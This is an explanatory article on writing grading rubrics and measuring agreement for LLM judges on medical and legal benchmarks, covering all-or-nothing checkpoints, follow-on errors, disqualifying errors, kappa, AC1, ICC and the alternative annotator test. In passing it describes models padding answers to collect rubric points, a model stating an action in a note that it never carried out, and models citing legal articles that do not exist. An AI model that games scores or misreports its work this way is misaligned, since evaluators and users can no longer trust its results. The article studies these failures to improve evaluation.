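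Most of the rubrics described so far add up points, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. A stricter design requires the answer to pass every line. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks in which a model looks things up in a patient's electronic record, places orders and writes notes. Each task has an average of 6.7 checkpoints, and a model must pass all of a task's checkpoints to complete it. A model that passed each checkpoint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a task with the average number of checkpoints only about 49% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model in the original test, completed 46% of the tasks.

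This design suits clinical work, where an excellent note does not make up for a missing prescription. It also means that one badly worded checkpoint can fail an otherwise perfect run.

Some qualities of a good answer are hard to list in a rubric. Nagl describes German grading sheets that reserve some points for method and style. Some sheets tie these points to named criteria, with a proposed share of 15% to 25% of the total. Others let the grader award them on overall impression, which Nagl rejects for LLM judges because nobody can check how the judge used the points. Without such points, however, a rubric could miss quality that experts recognise but can't easily itemise. In JudgmentBench, for example, lawyers recovered the intended order of quality much better by comparing answers in pairs than by scoring them with rubrics. As a compromise, Nagl suggests a small overall component, perhaps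 a tenth of the points, that the grader can award only with a written reason.

### Credit for reasoning or for results

In a legal answer, the reasoning usually deserves most of the credit. If a rubric gives points for concluding that a claim succeeds, a candidate can earn them by guessing, and a well-argued answer that reaches the opposite conclusion loses them. Nagl recommends giving credit for stating the legal requirement, applying it to the facts and weighing the arguments.

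Some tasks require grading the result separately from what the model writes about it. A common failure in *PhysicianBench* was that the model wrote the right action in its note but never placed the order. A judge reading only the note could easily give full marks. Liu and colleagues therefore use code to check whether the order exists in the record, with the right drug, dose and frequency. An LLM judge grades clinical reasoning and documentation as pass, partial or fail.

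*InclusionMed* (2026), which combines several medical benchmarks into one index, has a private set of 312 diagnostic cases. Under its rubric, an answer to one of these cases counts as perfect only if it gives the correct main diagnosis and makes no unsupported diagnostic claims.

### When one step depends on another

Scores on separate criteria are easy to add up if the criteria are independent, but legal questions often depend on each other. In an invented case, a buyer wants damages for a late delivery. Question A, worth 4 points, is whether the buyer and seller made a contract. Question B, worth 6, is whether the seller broke it. If there was no contract, question B doesn't arise.

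Following Nagl's analysis, the rubric has to distinguish three situations:

- **The candidate gives a defensible "no" to A.** The facts allow either answer, and the candidate argues well that there was no contract. B then earns nothing and loses nothing. The exception is a task that asks candidates to discuss the remaining questions anyway, in which case the rubric should still expect B.
- **The candidate gives a wrong "no" to A.** The candidate loses points on A. Leaving out B, or reaching a wrong result because of A, is a *follow-on error*, meaning a fault that exists only because of the earlier one. The marker should judge the later steps against the candidate's own decision, since deducting the full points again would punish one mistake twice. How much the wrong decision should cost overall is up to the examiner.
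- **The candidate makes a new mistake inside B.** Suppose the candidate denies the contract but goes on to discuss the delivery date in case the court disagrees, and applies the wrong rule on deadlines. That mistake has nothing to do with A, so it counts in its own right.

This settles which mistakes to count, but not the total number of points available. If the total stays at 10, a candidate who earns full marks on A with a defensible "no" gets 4 out of 10, the same as a candidate who answers A well and then ignores a question that does arise. If the total shrinks to 4, the candidate with the defensible "no" gets 100% for less work, and beats someone who discussed both questions and earned 9 out of 10. Shrinking the total would also help a candidate who wrongly denied the contract, since 2 points for A would then be 50% instead of 20%.

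No formula can fix this, because an expert has to judge how much legal work a good "no" requires compared with a good "yes". Nagl proposes a separate path through the rubric for each defensible route, with points set so that equally good answers score the same regardless of length. For example, the examiner might decide that a convincing "no" needs a fuller discussion of the evidence than a "yes", and assign more points to that discussion.

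The judge also needs instructions. It must record why a step is missing, and when an answer contradicts itself, it must not simply choose the path that scores best. Answers that take an unforeseen route should go to an expert. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on either alternative routes or follow-on errors, so it is unclear how well current judges would handle these cases.

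Follow-on errors occur in medicine too. Liu and colleagues found that most documentation failures by the two models they compared in detail came from earlier errors in the same task. Counting these failures may make the models look worse at writing notes than they are, but it doesn't change whether they completed the task, since one failed checkpoint fails the whole task.

### Errors that should fail the whole answer

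Adding up points can also produce scores that are too high. In the warfarin example from the first section, an answer that met all three positive criteria but also suggested ibuprofen would score 6 out of 10, though many doctors would say it should fail.

A *rule for disqualifying errors* lists in advance the errors that put an answer below the pass mark regardless of its other merits. The rubric can enforce the rule with a large deduction or a cap on the grade. In the Polish procurement exam from the first section, for example, candidates pass only if they score at least 50 of 100 points and make no "cardinal errors" in the judgment they write.

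Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave the three models the exam under the same time limits as human candidates. GPT-4o was the judge and used eight criteria from the official committee's documents.

| Judgment written by | Use of legal provisions, out of 30: committee | Use of legal provisions: GPT-4o | Total out of 100: committee | Total: GPT-4o |
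|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

All three judgments would have failed because of their cardinal errors, even with more points. Claude's cited articles that do not exist, GPT-4.1's addressed a legal problem that was not in the case, and Bielik's was dated before the appeal it was deciding. GPT-4o missed most of these errors. Its scores for the three judgments were within 5 points of each other, while the committee's were spread over 29, and it ranked Claude's judgment first, while the committee ranked GPT-4.1's first.

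The two sets of marks were much closer on style and language. The committee gave 7, 7 and 3 points out of 10, and GPT-4o gave 8 to each. Committee members said that the judgments had looked convincing at first glance, and GPT-4o may have been marking how convincing they looked.

None of the eight criteria mentioned cardinal errors, so GPT-4o had no instruction to fail a judgment because of one. Adding such a rule might not have helped much, because GPT-4o would first have had to detect the error. One criterion was already whether the judgment used existing and applicable law, and GPT-4o still gave 28 out of 30 to a judgment with invented articles.

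More specific criteria might have worked better. Three criteria broad enough to apply to almost any judgment carried 80 of the 100 points. The committee faulted Bielik, for example, for confusing a ban on supplementing documents with the question of whether the bid met the requirements. A rubric could include a criterion for that distinction, but Karp and colleagues did not test such a rubric. Their study also covers only three judgments and one LLM judge, which is now far behind the best models, so it shows how badly an LLM judge can fail but not how often.

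Examiners disagree about which errors should disqualify an answer, which is why Nagl wants each grading sheet to name them in advance. Disqualifying rules also allow a single judging mistake to fail an answer, so it makes sense to keep the list of errors short and have an expert confirm each disqualification.

### Who writes the first draft

Experts usually write better rubrics than models do, but they are slow. Nagl cites a Chinese legal benchmark in which each item, including its rubric, took about three hours of expert time. In the comparisons Nagl reviewed, model-written rubrics were worse than expert ones, but the models had no reference solution, which probably put them at a disadvantage. In another study, having a model elaborate on human-written rubrics lowered the judge's agreement with people.

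A reference solution helps in writing a rubric, but it shows only one good answer. It doesn't show how many points each step deserves or which other answers are equally good. Nagl suggests that a model drafting a rubric should label each criterion by source, so that the expert can see which criteria restate the solution and which the model added. Gumus has a similar safeguard for one line of the *EvidenceAgentBench* template, which counts towards the score only once a physician has confirmed it.

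*MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from online medical consultations in China, uses a model to draft the rubric's criteria and weights from the case and the reply the patient's doctor gave. Physicians then point out missing criteria, wrong weights and neglected risks, and the rounds continue until they have no more comments.

Starting from a draft saves a lot of typing, but the draft may leave out whatever the original doctor forgot, and the physician reviewing it may not notice the gap. Having the physician list the most important points before opening the draft could reduce this problem.

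### Testing and changing the wording

Even an expert can write an ambiguous criterion, and often doesn't notice the ambiguity. The warfarin rubric includes the criterion "Describes symptoms that need emergency care". Suppose an answer says, "See a doctor if it gets worse." One expert marks the criterion as met and another does not. Both understand the medicine, but they disagree about what counts as describing a symptom.

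The usual way to find such problems is to have several experts mark the same sample of answers separately and then discuss the criteria on which they differ. Here they might change the line to "Names at least one warning sign, such as a sudden severe headache, and says to seek emergency care". They then need to mark all the answers again on that line, even those they had agreed on, because the new wording can change those marks too. Nagl also recommends that when a defect turns up after grading has begun, the rubric's owner issue a new version, document the change and regrade every affected answer.

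In *PatientAgentBench*, licensed clinicians first did three practice rounds on separate conversations. After each round, the researchers analysed where the clinicians and a panel of LLM judges disagreed. The clinicians then scored 75 conversations, and the researchers used systematic disagreements with the judges to find and clarify ambiguous rubrics.

The practice rounds probably made the clinicians more consistent. But they may also have moved the clinicians' standards towards the judges', which would make the later agreement less impressive. The clinicians could avoid this by marking a first sample before seeing any of the judges' scores.

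Liu and colleagues focused on keeping track of the changes. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks in *PhysicianBench* in three stages:

1. A physician goes through a checklist that covers the clarity of the instructions, the medical accuracy, the checkpoints and the consistency of the patient record, and writes comments.
2. An AI agent turns the comments into specific edits. For each edit, it records the comment behind it, the text before and after, and the reason. If a change to one file requires a change to another, the agent groups the two together.
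3. Physicians approve or reject each edit. A rejection sends the task back to the second stage, and the cycle continues until they have approved everything.

This procedure lets an expert check one correction without rereading the whole task, and it prevents the agent from changing something else unnoticed. It works less well for faults that nobody commented on in the first stage, since the later stages concentrate on the edits. Approving a checkpoint's wording also doesn't test it, since two physicians can approve the same line and then apply it differently to the same answer.

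OpenAI built HealthBench Professional from conversations between physicians and a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. The benchmark has 525 cases, each with its own rubric. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's paper, at least three physicians adjudicated every example over three phases.

OpenAI also adjusts the scores for length. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and rubrics tend to reward included content more often than they penalize excess. For example, about 70% of the HealthBench criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* used described content to include, and 30% described content to avoid. Without the adjustment, a model could raise its score by adding every fact the rubric might reward.

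*InclusionMed* marked eight answers per case for each model. It applied the length adjustment to each mark before averaging all 4,200, and clipped only the final average to the reporting range. *MedRealMM* instead puts a length limit in the rubric, because its consultations come from a platform with a strict limit for doctors. A limit in the rubric can be tailored to each case, whereas a general adjustment is easier to apply but may penalise an answer that needed to be long.

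### When experts change their standards

Experts can also disagree with their own earlier marks. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners create automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading, which the researchers called *criteria drift*.

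They saw two forms of it. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they had not expected, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output in which one of the names was not a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they decided it was enough if most of the names were. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

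Participants also found that people interpreted the same words differently. They all wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, but one participant wanted the model not to extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another only wanted the "#" removed. The software wrote the same check for both. It looked for the "#" character, so it was right only for the second participant.

The study is small, and the participants were not doctors or lawyers. But they could not foresee every kind of answer even for tweets, and one said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." An expert writing a medical rubric probably couldn't foresee every kind of answer either.

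Drift can improve a rubric. If an answer reveals a danger that the rubric does not cover, the rubric should change. But changing a criterion from "all" to "most" because models often fail it lowers the standard to what models can do. These two kinds of change can look the same in a list of edits, so the reason for each edit is worth recording. Using sample answers from several models also helps, since criteria revised while reading one model's answers may come to fit that model's typical answers.

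Criteria drift makes it unrealistic to write the final rubric before anyone has seen an answer. Experts can still follow Nagl's rule of fixing the rubric before grading if they first try a draft on sample answers, then freeze it for the answers that count.

### Predicting the mark from the wording

A well-worded criterion should make the judge look closely at the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well they could predict a judge's verdicts without seeing the answers. They had four small models answer questions from HealthBench, and had two of them also answer research questions from the ResearchRubrics benchmark. A judge, Qwen2.5-7B, marked each criterion as met or not met. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the criterion's text alone.

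The classifier did better than chance. It scored above 0.5, and sometimes above 0.8, on standard accuracy measures, even after adjustment for one verdict being more common than the other.

This does not prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Small models will often fail a criterion that requires an exact dose and often pass one that requires a polite tone, so a classifier could predict many verdicts correctly even if the judge were perfect. HealthBench also repeats its shared criteria across many conversations. If the same criterion appeared in both the training and the test data, the classifier could predict its verdicts from how often answers met it in training. Repetition would not explain the result on ResearchRubrics, where each question has its own rubric.

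Bagaria and colleagues recognised the problem of difficulty and ran two further tests. In the first, another model wrote one answer meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict flipped for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

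These results are more worrying, because differences in difficulty between criteria can't explain them. Some of the failures may come from the test, since a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the paired answers and reversed criteria and may have made mistakes. The judge was also a small model, much weaker than GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual judge. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust small judges, but it doesn't show that stronger judges have the same problem or that the wording caused the verdicts.

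A better test of the wording would be to train the same classifier on physicians' marks. If it predicted those marks equally well, the explanation would probably be difficulty. HealthBench's published physician marks cover only its 34 shared criteria, which don't vary enough for a good test.

The reversal test is still useful for writing a rubric. For each criterion, an expert can write one short answer that clearly meets it and one that clearly doesn't, then check whether the judge tells them apart. If it doesn't, the expert can try clearer wording or a stronger judge before the criterion affects any published score.

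## What the agreement statistics measure

A benchmark owner needs to know whether two markers who apply the rubric separately would give the same marks. The usual check is to have both mark the same answers and calculate an agreement statistic. The choice of statistic matters because two common ones can come out at 0.44 and 0.88 on the same marks.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Suppose two markers each decide whether 100 answers meet a criterion. Here are two possible results:

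| | Both say "met" | Only marker 1 says "met" | Only marker 2 says "met" | Both say "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Set B | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

*Percent agreement*, written $p_o$, is the share of answers that get the same mark from both. It is 90% in both sets.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

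$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of answers that each marker calls "met", and $p_e$ is how often the markers would agree if they kept those shares but assigned their marks at random. In set A, both markers say "met" half the time, so $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. In set B, both say "met" 90% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

Percent agreement and kappa often differ. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found kappas 34 to 41 points below percent agreement for 21 judges on one benchmark. Part of that gap arose because their percentages left out ties.

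### Three alternatives for yes-or-no marks

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two marks on the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two marks drawn at random from the full set. With two markers and yes-or-no marks, alpha is almost the same as kappa, but alpha also works with more markers, with numerical scales, and when some markers skipped some answers.

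*Gwet's AC1* has the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of luck. For yes-or-no marks it is

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of "met" among all the marks. This estimate is highest when "met" and "not met" are equally common and shrinks as one of them becomes rare, whereas kappa's estimate grows.

*Macro F1* makes no correction for luck. It scores the two kinds of mark separately and averages them:

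$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+b+c} + \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of answers that both markers call "met", $d$ is the number that both call "not met", and $b$ and $c$ are the disagreements. "Not met" counts for half of the result even if it is rare.

The table below compares all five statistics. In set C, the first marker again labels 90 answers "met", but the second labels every answer "met" without reading any.

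| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

### Is it a defect that kappa depends on prevalence?

*Prevalence* is the share of answers that meet the criterion. Statisticians disagree about whether kappa should fall when prevalence is very high or very low.

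The case against kappa is that it can change even if the markers' skill does not. Suppose two markers are each right 95% of the time, independently of each other. They agree on 90.5% of answers however many answers meet the criterion, but their kappa is 0.81 if half of them do and 0.49 if 94% do. Most of the difference between sets A and B could therefore come from the share of answers that meet the criterion. This matters for benchmarks because, as Gumus points out, answers meet most criteria most of the time, so kappa can be low even when the markers rarely disagree.

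The case for kappa is that the rarer verdict is often the one that matters. In set B, the first marker failed ten answers, and the second agreed on only five of them. If the criterion is about a dangerous drug interaction, that is a bad result, and the 90% agreement hides it. In set C, a marker who reads nothing gets a kappa of zero but an AC1 of 0.89, slightly higher than the real marker's AC1 in set B.

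Both sides are right because the two statistics suit different uses. Kappa is a poor measure for comparing markers' skill across benchmarks with different prevalence, while AC1 doesn't reliably show whether a judge detects rare failures. Gumus reports AC1 and macro F1 alongside kappa. Publishing the four counts would be even better because readers could calculate whichever statistic they need.

*ClinConsensus* uses macro F1 because a marker can't get a high value by being right only about the more common mark. It compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 criterion marks and got values from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on which model had written the answers. Agreement was lowest on answers from Kimi K2.5, with macro F1 below 0.6 on 28% of the cases, compared with 5% to 7% for the three models with the highest agreement. Agreement measured on one model's answers may therefore not hold for another's.

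### Marks on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats 8 against 9 as just as bad a disagreement as 2 against 9. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. Lamichhane and Yue (2026), in *TripleGrader*, a tool for grading facts that software has extracted from text, use the common quadratic version:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{N^2}$$

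$O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that the first marker scored $i$ and the second scored $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $N$ is the highest score on the scale. A four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference.

The choice of weights can change kappa greatly. The two experts in the previous section never gave the same number but were always within two points of each other. Their unweighted kappa is −0.09, and their quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.87. Readers therefore can't interpret a kappa reported for a scale unless the paper names the weights.

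Weighted kappa also depends on how varied the answers are. In an example from Lamichhane and Yue, three graders scored four items from 0 to 10. Their grades were within a point of each other on three items, but on the fourth, one grader gave 3 and the others gave 9 and 10. A version of weighted kappa for three or more graders was −0.32, which looks like less agreement than guessing would produce. Eleven of the 12 grades were between 7 and 10, so random grades would also have differed little, and the one large disagreement dominated the result. Adding a terrible item that all three graders scored 1 would have raised the value to about 0.70 by including an easy distinction, although the graders would be no better at separating good items from slightly better ones.

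Benchmark owners can inflate agreement without meaning to. A test sample that mixes excellent answers with very poor ones will produce a higher kappa or correlation than a sample of answers from similar models, yet benchmarks are often needed to distinguish between similar models.

### One marker and a panel

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can describe either a single marker or the average of a panel. If $V_a$ is the variance between answers and $V_e$ is the variance from markers' disagreements, then the ICC for one marker and for the mean of $k$ markers are

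$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{V_a}{V_a + V_e}, \qquad \text{ICC}_k = \frac{V_a}{V_a + V_e/k}$$

Averaging divides the markers' noise by $k$ but leaves the differences between answers as they were. The *Spearman–Brown formula* expresses the second value in terms of the first:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1}$$

For the 17 law professors from the first section, the formula turns the single professor's .58 into 17 × .58 / (1 + 16 × .58), or .96, which matches the figure for their average grade. The increase comes entirely from averaging, since no professor graded any better in the panel than alone. Even a panel of three would have reached .81. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between professors, so if all 17 had misread the same statute, their average grade would still reflect that mistake.

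An *absolute agreement* ICC is lower if one marker is always two points stricter than another, but a *consistency* ICC is not. Ordinary correlation is also unaffected by severity. Nagl points out that it can be 1 even if every grade is three points too high. Such an error wouldn't change a ranking of models, but it could decide who passes an exam.

| Statistic | Question it answers | Data it suits |
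|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often do two markers give the same mark? | Categories, with prevalence reported beside it |
| Cohen's kappa | How much better than luck is that agreement? | Two markers, categories without an order |
| Weighted kappa | The same, with credit for near misses | Two markers, ordered scale |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How much less do markers disagree than random marks would? | Any number of markers, any scale, missing marks |
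| Gwet's AC1 | How much better than luck is the agreement, if luck matters less when one mark is rare? | Categories with very high or low prevalence |
| Macro F1 | Do markers agree on the rare mark as well as the common one? | Yes-or-no marks, often a judge against experts |
| ICC for one marker | How far can one marker's scores be trusted to separate answers? | Numerical scores |
| ICC for a panel mean | How far can the panel's average be trusted to do so? | Numerical scores averaged over markers |

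### Why a judge should not be compared with a majority

Papers often report that a judge agrees with experts more than experts agree with each other. Many of these papers compare the judge with the experts' majority or average but compare each expert with another individual expert, which gives the judge an easier test.

Suppose all markers are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion, independently of one another. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, of answers. The majority of three such markers is right 89.6% of the time. A fourth marker with the same skill agrees with that majority on 0.896 × 0.8 + 0.104 × 0.2, or about 74%, of answers. This is six points higher than the agreement between two individual markers, so the fourth marker looks better than the others even though all four are equally accurate.

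Comparing each expert with a majority that includes the expert's own vote biases the comparison in the experts' favor instead. Each of the three would then agree with the majority on 84% of answers.

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, provide a real case. Their benchmark, from the evaluation company Vals AI, has 413 questions about US law, each with a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. To choose a judge, they had three attorneys and three language models mark 341 criteria on 45 answers:

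| Marker | Compared with | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | majority of attorneys | 87.4% | .715 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | majority of attorneys | 87.4% | .726 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | majority of attorneys | 86.5% | .708 |
| Attorneys | each other | 83.4% | .644 |

Drozdov and colleagues conclude that all three judges meet or exceed the human baseline. In the text, they describe the attorneys' 83.4% as agreement with the majority, but in the caption of their results table they describe it as agreement between pairs of attorneys. The caption is probably right, because the table leaves the attorneys' false-pass and false-fail rates blank, and those rates make sense only when measured against a majority.

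A fourth attorney would probably have agreed with the same majority between 83.4% and about 89% of the time. Pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, which would imply the higher figure if the attorneys were interchangeable and equally likely to err on every criterion. The lower figure would apply if they agreed perfectly on most criteria and split at random on the rest, because the majority would then be no easier to match than a single attorney. All three judges' agreement with the majority falls within this range, so the data are consistent with judges that are about as good as an attorney but don't show that the judges are better.

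The order also changes when whole answers are compared. This benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5.4 matched the majority on 86.7% of answers (kappa .71), and the attorneys matched it on 87.9% (kappa .74).

Agreement figures also don't show the direction of the errors. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each disagreed with the majority on 12.6% of the criteria, but Gemini was stricter. GPT-5.4 had 5.6% false passes and 7.0% false fails, compared with 2.9% and 9.7% for Gemini. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 partly because its errors were more balanced, even though Gemini had the higher kappa.

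The same problem arises with numerical grades. On the German case solutions from the previous section, a judge's scores correlated at .76 with the mean of three experts. A fourth expert of the same quality would be expected to correlate at roughly .73 with that mean, so the judge's lead over a person is small at best. The lead looks much larger if the .76 is compared with the ICC of .63 that Nagl gives for a single expert. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a benchmark of Greek bar exam questions, describes a similar mismatch in its own method. It compares its two lawyers with each other, but compares its judges with the lawyers' combined scores.

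### What MedHELM compared

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 35 medical benchmarks, uses a jury of three language models to score open answers. Each model rates accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5, and the score is the mean of the nine ratings. The jury's ICC with clinicians was .47, compared with .43 between clinicians, and Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with one another.

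The jury's ICC of .47 is between its mean rating and the mean of at least two clinicians, whereas the .43 is an average over pairs of individual clinicians. If two clinicians rated each answer, a third clinician of the same quality would have an ICC of about .50 with their mean, slightly higher than the jury's .47.

Both figures are also ICCs for the average of two sets of scores, which are higher than ICCs for a single set. Reversing the Spearman–Brown formula gives single-set ICCs of about .31 and .27. Neither is high, so the jury was compared with a weak baseline.

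Before calculating either figure, Bedi and colleagues rescaled every rater's scores to the same mean and spread. This removes differences in severity, so a jury that scored every answer one point too high would not get a lower figure. The result therefore measures consistency, although they describe it as absolute agreement.

In the same study, BERTScore, a program that compares an answer's wording with that of a reference text, had an ICC of .44 with the clinicians. BERTScore does not check whether the medical content is correct, so an ICC above .43 is not enough to justify replacing a clinician.

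The sample had only 56 items from two benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for the jury's overall ICC of .47 runs from .10 to .69. The jury's ICC was lower than the clinicians' on clinical notes (.31 versus .46) but higher on answers to patients' questions (.63 versus .52). The overall figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the jury would work on a third kind of task.

### The alternative annotator test

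A fair comparison would give the judge and each expert the same target. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test. It needs at least three experts and usually 50 to 100 answers, chosen at random. The steps are:

1. **Leave out one expert.** The remaining experts' marks become the target.
2. **Compare both with the target.** On each answer, measure how close the judge is to the remaining experts and how close the left-out expert is. For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same mark. For numbers, it depends on the size of the differences.
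3. **Count wins.** The judge wins an answer if it is at least as close as the left-out expert. The expert wins if the reverse is true, so a tie counts for both.
4. **Test the difference.** Let $\bar d$ be the expert's share of wins minus the judge's. A one-sided t-test checks whether $\bar d$ is clearly below an allowance, $\varepsilon$, using $t = (\bar d - \varepsilon)/(s/\sqrt{n})$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of answers. The allowance exists because a judge is much cheaper than an expert, so a slightly worse judge may still be worth using.
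5. **Repeat for every expert and correct the results.** Running several tests makes a lucky pass more likely. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction adjusts for this and suits tests that share data, as these do.
6. **Calculate the winning rate.** This is the share of experts against whom the judge passed. The judge passes overall if the rate is at least 0.5, which with three experts means at least two of them.

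Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the test to *LEXam*, a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Three legal experts each spent about ten hours marking the same 50 answers from 0 to 10 against a professor's model answer. Their marks differed by 1.95 points on average, and their mean quadratic-weighted kappa was .49. The judge's mark was the lowest of those given by GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, which limits the effect of any model that is too generous.

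Suppose the experts gave an answer 4, 6 and 7, and the judge gave it 5. With the third expert left out, the target is 5, the mean of the other two. The third expert is two points away and the judge is exactly right, so the judge wins. Over all 50 answers, the results were:

| Left-out expert | Answers the judge won | Answers the expert won | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 | 14 | .002 |
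| Expert 2 | 34 | 16 | .009 |
| Expert 3 | 37 | 13 | .001 |

For expert 2, $\bar d$ is (16 − 34)/50, or −0.36. Fan and colleagues set the allowance to zero, so the judge had to be better than each expert. It beat all three, so its winning rate was 1.00.

This is much better evidence than a comparison with a majority, but a pass only supports replacing one expert marker, which is a lower standard than matching a panel. The judge's marks were closer to two experts' marks than the third expert's were, and one expert's marks are noisy. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always predicts the experts' majority or mean. A judge can therefore outperform an expert by marking consistently and avoiding individual quirks, without understanding the law any better.

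The experts co-authored *LEXam* and had seen the judge's instructions before marking. Outside lawyers might have marked by somewhat different standards. Fan and colleagues also used the same 50 answers to compare several possible judges before choosing this one, so a good result on those answers is a little less surprising.

The allowance matters in other studies too. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 when the human markers were experts. With that allowance, enough answers and no ties, a judge could pass even if the expert was closer on 59 of every 100 answers and the judge on only 41. That may be acceptable in exchange for cheaper marking, but passing the test doesn't show that the judge is as good as an expert.

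Results can also differ between criteria. In one of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, people had rated features of skin lesions in photographs. All the models tested on this dataset passed on features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Pooling the criteria would hide this difference.

The test requires several experts to mark the same answers, which is too expensive for many benchmarks. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes an alternative for cases without shared markers. This alternative checks whether agreement across all the human marks stays about as high when the model replaces a person.

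### How many answers are enough

A statistic from a small sample can be far from the value that a larger one would give. A 95% *confidence interval* shows the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For kappa, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, and a simple approximation of the standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

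In set A above, this gives an interval of about 0.68 to 0.92. In set B it gives 0.12 to 0.77, even though both sets have 100 answers and 90% agreement. Set B's interval is wider because kappa depends heavily on the failed answers, and set B has very few of them. If failures are rare, the benchmark's owner should collect more of them for testing and report that failures are more common in the sample than in the benchmark.

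Studies that use expensive experts often have wide intervals around their agreement statistics. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) tested whether a jury of language models could detect whether a clinical summary contained certain facts. The jury's kappa with the majority of seven physicians was .81, with an interval from .66 to .92. For a single physician it was .67, with an interval from .49 to .83. In a formal test, the jury was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse than a physician by more than a set margin. The data reasonably support that conclusion, which is more modest than the gap between .81 and .67 might suggest.

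The formula for the standard error assumes that every mark is an independent piece of evidence. On a rubric benchmark this is rarely true. If a question is ambiguous, markers will probably disagree about many of the answers to it, and on several criteria for each answer. Marks that share a question are *clustered*, and they contain less information than the same number of marks from separate questions. The *design effect* measures the loss:

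$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of marks per question and $\rho$ is the ICC of marks within a question. Dividing the number of marks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent marks.

Drozdov and colleagues calculated the design effect for their benchmark's main results. Thirteen models answered every question, and the ICC for whether an answer was fully correct was 0.40. The design effect is therefore 1 + 12 × 0.40, or 5.8, so the 5,369 results give about as much information about average pass rates as 926 independent ones.

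Their test of the judges is also clustered, since its 341 criteria come from only 15 questions, about 23 each. If the marks were independent, the confidence interval around GPT-5.4's 87.4% agreement would be about 3.5 points either way, just narrow enough to exclude the attorneys' 83.4%. An intraclass correlation of only 0.1 within questions would widen it to more than 6 points either way, enough to include 83.4%. The differences between the judges are even smaller. The gap between 87.4% and 86.5% is three criteria out of 341.

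A *cluster bootstrap* gives a confidence interval without requiring an estimate of the design effect. A program draws questions at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original sample. It keeps all the marks for each question drawn, recalculates the statistic, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Drozdov and colleagues used this method for pass rates by area of law. Gumus resampled medical reviews rather than individual questions, because some reviews supplied two questions each.

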